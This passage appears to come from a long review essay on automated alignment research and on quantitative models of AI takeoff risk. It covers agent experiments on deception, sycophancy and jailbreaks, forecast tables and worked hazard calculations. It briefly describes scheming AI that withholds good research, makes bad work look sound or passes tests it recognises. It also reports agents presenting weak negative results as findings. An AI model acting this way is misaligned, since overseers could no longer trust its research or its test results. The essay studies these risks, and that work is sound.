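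The input to alignment research is also hard to count, because much of the work happens inside AI companies. The reports that Cotra wants from these companies would help count it.

### Automated research on known failures

Some alignment failures have public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used benchmarks for ten such failures to test whether AI agents could find better training methods on their own. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

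For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the result with the other agents. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the target model's general abilities.

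The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that is honest 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which heavily penalises uneven results. For example, fractions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.38 but a geometric mean of 0.25. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

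For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used the best methods to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and found similar gains. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

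The human comparison covered seven of the failures. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each developing a method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the human result. Only four of the seven had a human method that scored above zero without damaging general abilities, and on those the agents needed 8.6 hours.

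An agent costs about $4 an hour in AI usage, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so a single human proposal could cost $1,200. The two results aren't directly comparable, and Chen and colleagues don't treat them that way. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the ninefold difference in cost doesn't measure a difference in productivity. The experiment does show that trying many ideas is now cheap when a computer can grade them.

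A smaller experiment is closer to what would happen during takeoff, when each AI system helps to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested over 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten chosen failures. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models.

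### Whether more agents would help

Gan and Greenblatt both need to know how safety progress grows with the amount of labour or compute. The experiment is only weak evidence on this, because every main run used the same number of agents, five. In a test on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1 percent when they couldn't. The score was about a third higher with sharing, but each figure comes from a single run.

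The agents also tended to converge on the same idea. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. With this much overlap, a hundred agents would probably duplicate a lot of work, which means a low λ for safety. But more variety did not clearly help. Runs with more varied ideas did not score higher, and when the agents had to use novel methods, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy.

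To estimate λ, someone would have to give the same problem to teams of, say, 5, 50 and 500 agents for the same length of time. If λ were 0.5, a team of 500 would make progress ten times as fast as a team of 5. This experiment looks affordable for failures that have benchmarks, since 500 agents would cost about $2,000 an hour, plus the cost of chips.

### Open-ended research

AI agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, which matters for alignment. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional money for experiments.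 The papers' original authors then graded the results.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and the researchers were impressed by the agents' literature surveys. But the agents tested their most promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and presented weak negative results as findings. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

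A larger budget would not have fixed this, because both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems. If engineering took 70 percent of the time on such a project and human judgement took the rest, agents that did the engineering instantly would make the project 3.3 times as fast, and adding more agents wouldn't speed it up further.

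Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agent did badly on both the alignment question and the other one, which suggests that it struggles with open-ended research in general.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports more favourable results, but it relies on an automated reviewer, so the expert grades deserve more weight. Papers by Anthropic's coding agent averaged 5.45, between the averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). The two human averages are only 0.25 apart, while the scores of the agent's papers had a standard deviation of 0.70, so the reviewer barely separates accepted human papers from rejected ones. It also appears to be the same Stanford tool that recommended accepting early drafts in the experiment by Kirgis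 and colleagues.

Evidence also conflicts on whether agents need human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study from late October, instead finds that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because agents in the later study had to create benchmarks, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied them. Human judgement may still be most valuable in alignment research for deciding what to measure.

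### Why easily checked work may come first

Joe Carlsmith attributes this pattern to differences in how people evaluate three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" research, such as making training more efficient, people only have to check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment is sound and a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof settles the question, so people have to judge the argument itself, and philosophers have a poor record of reaching agreement this way.

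Evaluation matters for automation because developers need to tell good work from bad, both when they train an AI researcher and when they decide whether to use its results. Capability research includes a lot of work that aims to raise a measurable score, while much alignment research is normal science and some is conceptual. If AI automates the work that is easiest to evaluate first, it will speed up capability research before it speeds up the hardest parts of alignment research.

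Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly hopeful. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical alignment work, including on better ways to evaluate AI systems, which would help to automate conceptual research later. Companies in every industry also want AI whose work they can check, so plenty of effort will go into the problem. His main worry about this argument is that the solutions could arrive after capability research has already taken off. And if the AI systems are scheming, people need much stricter checks, because a system could deliberately withhold good research or make bad research look good.

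The experiments by Chen and Kirgis fit his account well. Chen and colleagues in effect turned parts of alignment into research aimed at raising a measurable score, and the agents did well at it.

### A forecast of which field speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, tries to quantify this ordering by asking which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first. It scores five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI could speed up the area more easily. The table averages the scores by field and shows how much each factor adds to capability's lead.

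| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas | Effect on capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Labour, not compute, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine work more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Little harm from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
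| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |

The author concludes that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The exception is research on better pretraining algorithms, which needs so much compute that it scores 5.37 for ease of speeding up, behind three of the five safety areas. The areas that score highest are the software that turns models into agents (7.35) and training efficiency (7.09), and alignment theory scores lowest (4.04).

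The author spent about a week on the forecast, calls its uncertainty high and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The scores combine the author's ratings with ratings by AI chatbots. Capability's lead depends heavily on the weights, since the two most important factors nearly cancel out. Raising the weight on compute from 2.5 to 5 would make the averages 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capability. The scores have no unit of time, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean a few weeks or several years.

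One commenter thought the scores for task length were wrong. To improve an AI that can already do week-long tasks, capability researchers need to test it on tasks at least that long, so each test takes at least a week. Many kinds of alignment research can still use short tasks. Under the author's weights, even giving every capability area the lowest possible score for task length would only reduce capability's lead from 1.24 to 0.71.

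Chen and colleagues worry instead that slow experiments will hold back alignment. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train. More serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, in which case alignment may progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Both arguments are plausible, and researchers could test them by recording how long a typical experiment takes in each field as models improve.

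### What a year or two of research might achieve

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks safety research has become much more worthwhile because models have improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what makes AI go well or badly. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

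This supports models in which safety research becomes more productive as AI capability grows. However, Amodei does not quantify the effect, and he has a commercial interest in the view that companies can make AI safe without a long halt. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI.

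Part of this disagreement could be about the starting risk. Suppose safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month, as in Gan's model, and ignore the danger from existing systems in the meantime. Lowering the risk to 1 percent then takes 57 months if it starts at 75 percent and 27 months if it starts at 10 percent. Someone who thinks takeoff is very dangerous can therefore ask for about twice as much time as someone more optimistic, even if they agree about how productive research is.

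### From benchmarks to hazard

The table matches the experimental evidence to the quantities in the models.

| Quantity | Best evidence so far | What would measure it better |
|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of safety labour (δ) | Cheap agents beat one-shot human proposals on benchmarked failures | The same comparison with humans who can revise their ideas |
| Loss from duplicated work (λ) | Sharing results helped five agents in one test | Teams of very different sizes |
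| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | Scores rose throughout runs of up to two days | One stable measure over several years |
| How long safety knowledge lasts | Methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large | Old methods tested on each new generation of models |
| Share of research that AI can do | The engineering but not the judgement, in two projects | More projects and newer models |
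| Hazard removed by safety knowledge | None | Evidence linking measured failures to serious incidents |

The last row matters most, and benchmark results are far from filling it. If hazard fell in proportion to benchmark failures, the 23 percent improvement on sycophancy that the agents achieved within two days would equal about three months of safety progress at Gan's fitted rate. That is hard to believe, because the agents fixed one known problem in a small model that could never have caused a catastrophe, and nobody has checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

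Failures that no benchmark measures also limit how much this kind of research can achieve. If they account for 30 percent of the hazard, eliminating every benchmarked failure still leaves that 30 percent, however many agents do the work. In Gan's 18-month example, safety research has to cut the final system's hazard by a factor of 57 to meet the monthly cap. Work on benchmarked failures could do this alone only if all other failures made up less than 2 percent of the hazard. That is unlikely, because a scheming system that recognised the tests could pass them all.

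Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict, from the failures of earlier generations of AI, which new failures the next generation will have. Researchers could then build benchmarks for those failures before they appear. The share of new failures the model missed would also give a rough first estimate of how much danger the benchmarks don't cover.

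## How the models compare on one example

Until there is better evidence, the models' answers depend heavily on their builders' assumptions. Several models in the table do not include a takeoff, so their entries in the last column are extrapolations from their logic to a takeoff.

| Model | Choice | Taken as given | How risk depends on safety and capability | Does capable AI speed up safety research? | Effect of a faster takeoff |
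|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord and Cotton-Barratt | Kind and date of safety work | When AI arrives | Success rises with the logarithm of total work | No | More of the work has to come before takeoff |
| Cook and Corlouer | Yearly spending | When AGI arrives | S-curve in research and influence | Only through the optional fire alarm | Money saved for the end buys little |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Consumption given up for safety | Growth of technology | Hazard rises with technology and falls with sacrifice | No | Fewer dangerous years, but policy may lag |
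| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*; Growiec and Prettner | Whether or how long to run AI | Growth and danger from AI | Safety research plays no part | No | More risk is acceptable if growth rises and danger doesn't |
| Jones, on spending | Share of GDP for safety | Date and initial size of the risk | Falls exponentially to a floor | No | A larger share each year, with more risk left over |
| Binder and Bostrom | Launch date | Rate of safety progress | Launch risk falls by a fixed proportion a year, or in phases | Only in Bostrom's multiphase version | Less experience with near-final systems, unless developers pause |
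| Greenblatt | How well a company uses a 5 percent safety budget | Length of takeoff, speed of AI agents | AI keeps up if each agent can do 20 years of work in time | Yes | More risk, unless extra AI labour causes the speed |
| Gan | Shares of compute | Compute growth, a one-year limit on delay | Hazard rises with capability and falls exponentially with safety knowledge | Only in some variants | A cap on risk requires more productive safety research |
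| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's precautions | Capabilities, number of teams, enmity | Only the winner's precautions matter | No | Less room for precautions that take a fixed time |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm's split between speed and safety | Number of firms, their resources | Risk falls as firms put more into safety | No | If extra resources cause it, less risk with few firms and more with many |
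| Fudenberg and Koh | Each company's speed | Speed of safety progress | Constant hazard while capability is ahead of safety | No | Restraint is harder to sustain |

Some of these models seem to disagree only because they answer different questions. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model can't control when AGI arrives, so they can't recommend a delay. Bostrom can't recommend a budget because safety progress in his model costs nothing. A reader could accept both papers and favour spending faster now and pausing once AGI exists. But the modellers do disagree about whether safety progress comes from time or from AI labour, which greatly affects the answer.

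### One takeoff at three speeds

Suppose that the cumulative hazard of a takeoff is

H = 6.53 · e^(−S)

where S is safety knowledge at the end. This is an illustration and not a forecast. It borrows the fitted rate of safety progress from Gan, 0.0861 a month. Over 18 months S reaches 1.55 and H falls to 1.39, which is the 75 percent chance of catastrophe in AI Futures Project's example. With no safety research at all, catastrophe would be almost certain.

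If S grows by 0.0861 a month regardless of what AI systems do, a longer takeoff is much safer. If AI systems produce all the safety knowledge and do the same amount of work between capability levels however long takeoff lasts, its length makes no difference. In the table's mixed case, time and AI labour each supply half of the 1.55 growth in S over an 18-month takeoff.

| Source of safety knowledge | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months | 6 months, with state hazard | 18 months, with state hazard | 36 months, with state hazard |
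|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 98% | 75% | 25% | 93% | 75% | 36% |
| Half from each | 90% | 75% | 47% | 79% | 75% | 62% |
| AI labour | 75% | 75% | 75% | 60% | 75% | 88% |

The formula leaves out state hazard. The last three columns add it by assuming that half of the hazard in an 18-month takeoff grows in proportion to the takeoff's length. A slow takeoff is then more dangerous than a fast one if AI labour supplies the safety knowledge. If calendar time supplies about a third of that knowledge, the benefit of extra time cancels the added state hazard for takeoffs near 18 months. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether to hope for a slow takeoff.

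The formula also counts only the knowledge available at the end of takeoff, as if all the danger came from the final system. If danger builds up evenly throughout takeoff, the earlier systems get less protection. With the formula adjusted to keep the 18-month result at 75 percent, the results for calendar time become 88, 75 and 57 percent. The basic version therefore overstates how much the length of takeoff matters.

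Gan's own 36-month version keeps the risk at 75 percent, so the 25 percent figure for a 36-month takeoff is not Gan's result. The choice of what to hold fixed can even reverse a conclusion. If safety research is half as productive as Gan's fitted value, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when the systems are as dangerous as before. The cap raises the chance by 6.6 points when Gan makes the systems less dangerous to keep the risk at full speed at 75 percent.

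The inputs are also uncertain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tries rates of safety progress from 0.060 to 0.117 a month. The lowest rate corresponds to a risk of about 50 percent after a year's pause, and the highest to about 30 percent, instead of 40 percent. If the risk of an 18-month takeoff is kept at 75 percent, the risk of a 36-month takeoff is 38 percent at the lowest rate and 16 percent at the highest.

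The results depend even more on what the 75 percent refers to. Gan applies it to a company that already spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, but the same paper notes that Greenblatt gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. If 75 percent were the risk at S = 0, takeoffs of 6, 18 and 36 months would carry risks of 56, 25 and 6 percent.

### Exponential, threshold and floor

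In the example, protection is exponential, so research never stops reducing the hazard, and a month of it removes the same fraction of what remains in the tenth year as in the first. This assumption would be reasonable if the danger came from many separate faults, each with the same chance of being fixed in a given month.

If the danger instead comes from one missing idea, a threshold fits better, because research doesn't reduce the danger until someone finds the idea, which then solves the problem. Greenblatt's test of 20 years of work per agent is a threshold, and so is Fudenberg and Koh's rule that disaster can happen only while capability is ahead of safety. Cook and Corlouer's S-curve is a smoothed threshold. A cap on monthly risk creates a threshold even in an exponential model. In Gan's main case, the final system needs an S of at least 4.05 to stay under the cap, so a company that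 reaches only 4.0 exceeds the cap.

Jones's model includes a floor, which is the part of the risk that no amount of spending removes. In his random draws, the floor ranges from none to all of the initial risk. Alignment research might also face a floor, because it does little about some dangers, such as a government that deliberately uses obedient AI to seize power.

Suppose the example has a threshold, so that H stays at 6.53 until S reaches 2 and then drops to zero. S grows by 0.0861 a month, so it reaches 2 after about 23 months. Takeoffs of 6 and 18 months almost certainly end in catastrophe, while one of 36 months is safe. Extra research changes the outcome only if it raises S from below 2 to at least 2.

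Nobody knows where such a threshold would be. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 6.2, the 18-month takeoff again has a 75 percent risk, and each month of research lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points for six years. For the floor, suppose research has no effect on half of the hazard that remains at 18 months, so that H = 0.69 + 3.27 · e^(−S) and the risk never falls below 50 percent.

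| Form | Risk, 6 months | Risk, 18 months | Risk, 36 months | Points removed by month 6 | Points removed by month 18 | Points removed by month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 98% | 75% | 25% | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Threshold at S = 2 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown threshold | 92% | 75% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Floor at 50% | 93% | 75% | 57% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

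Under the exponential model, a month of research removes the most risk around month 22, when H is 1 and the risk is 63 percent. Before then, the hazard is so high that catastrophe remains likely even after research has removed much of it. By month 36, a month of research removes more than three times as much risk under the exponential model as with a floor.

The form also determines which takeoff speed people should prepare for. Suppose work done before takeoff adds 1 to S. Under the exponential, this lowers the risk by 22 points in the 6-month takeoff, 35 in the 18-month one and 15 in the 36-month one. Under the unknown threshold, it lowers the risk by 16 points in all three. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, it helps nearly four times as much in the 6-month takeoff as in the 36-month one. The advice to concentrate on fast takeoffs therefore depends a good deal on the form he chose.

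Finally, suppose humanity could choose how long to wait before building the final system, with safety knowledge growing by 0.0861 a month. Binder, who counts only extinction and puts other dangers at 0.1 percent a year, would wait 8.5 years, until the risk was about 0.1 percent. Under Bostrom's basic model, which counts people who die during the wait, the wait would end after 5.4 years, at a risk of 2.3 percent. A country that could delay only a year beyond an 18-month takeoff would have to build the system at 30 months, at a risk of 39 percent.

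With a known threshold at S = 2, Binder and Bostrom would both wait 23 months. Their moral disagreement affects the date only if research keeps removing small amounts of risk for years. Binder's 8.5-year wait relies on research cutting the hazard about 6,700-fold, at a rate that Gan fitted to a guess about a one-year pause. An exponential decline in hazard is convenient and perhaps adequate for modeling a year or two of research, but it is a weak basis for claims about very low levels of risk.

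### Assumptions most of the models share

Many of the main results use a single value for how productive safety research is. If the research is instead equally likely to achieve nothing or to be twice as productive as in the example, its average productivity is unchanged, but the risks for the three takeoffs become 95, 63 and 51 percent instead of 98, 75 and 25. Treating the average as certain therefore makes the length of takeoff look more important than it is. Most of the models also leave out the link Lifland suspects between slow takeoff and hard alignment, and this omission may exaggerate the benefit of a naturally slow takeoff.

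Most models that include a launch or a takeoff assume that the danger ends once it goes well. Growiec and Prettner do not make this assumption, which favours haste because people who finish sooner spend less time at risk. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be a series of gradual advances instead of a single launch, but he expects the same trade-offs to apply. He is probably right, though a gradual process would give people less opportunity to stop and check.

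The models also usually represent catastrophe as a single event that nobody survives to learn from, and omit smaller accidents. This omission probably makes them too pessimistic, because a serious accident could lead companies and governments to act. It could also make them too optimistic about a late pause, if an accident starts a rush to deploy untested defences.

The models usually assume that capability grows at a rate the policy under study doesn't affect. Gan notes that a company limited to using a fixed share of its compute for capability research could buy more compute to regain its speed. The limit would then slow AI development less than the model predicts. It could also slow development more than predicted if the company lost too much income from customers.

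The models of acceptable risk assume that the world without AI stays much as it is. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds economic growth from other sources to Jones's model and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk from AI.

Most of the models also assume that safety research doesn't advance capability. If a fifth of safety compute advances capability in Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 23.9 percentage points instead of lowering it. The compute floors still help as much, because Gan adjusts them to cause the same year of delay. Leaving out this effect may make extra safety research look safer than it is, especially under a rule that moves compute into safety late in takeoff.
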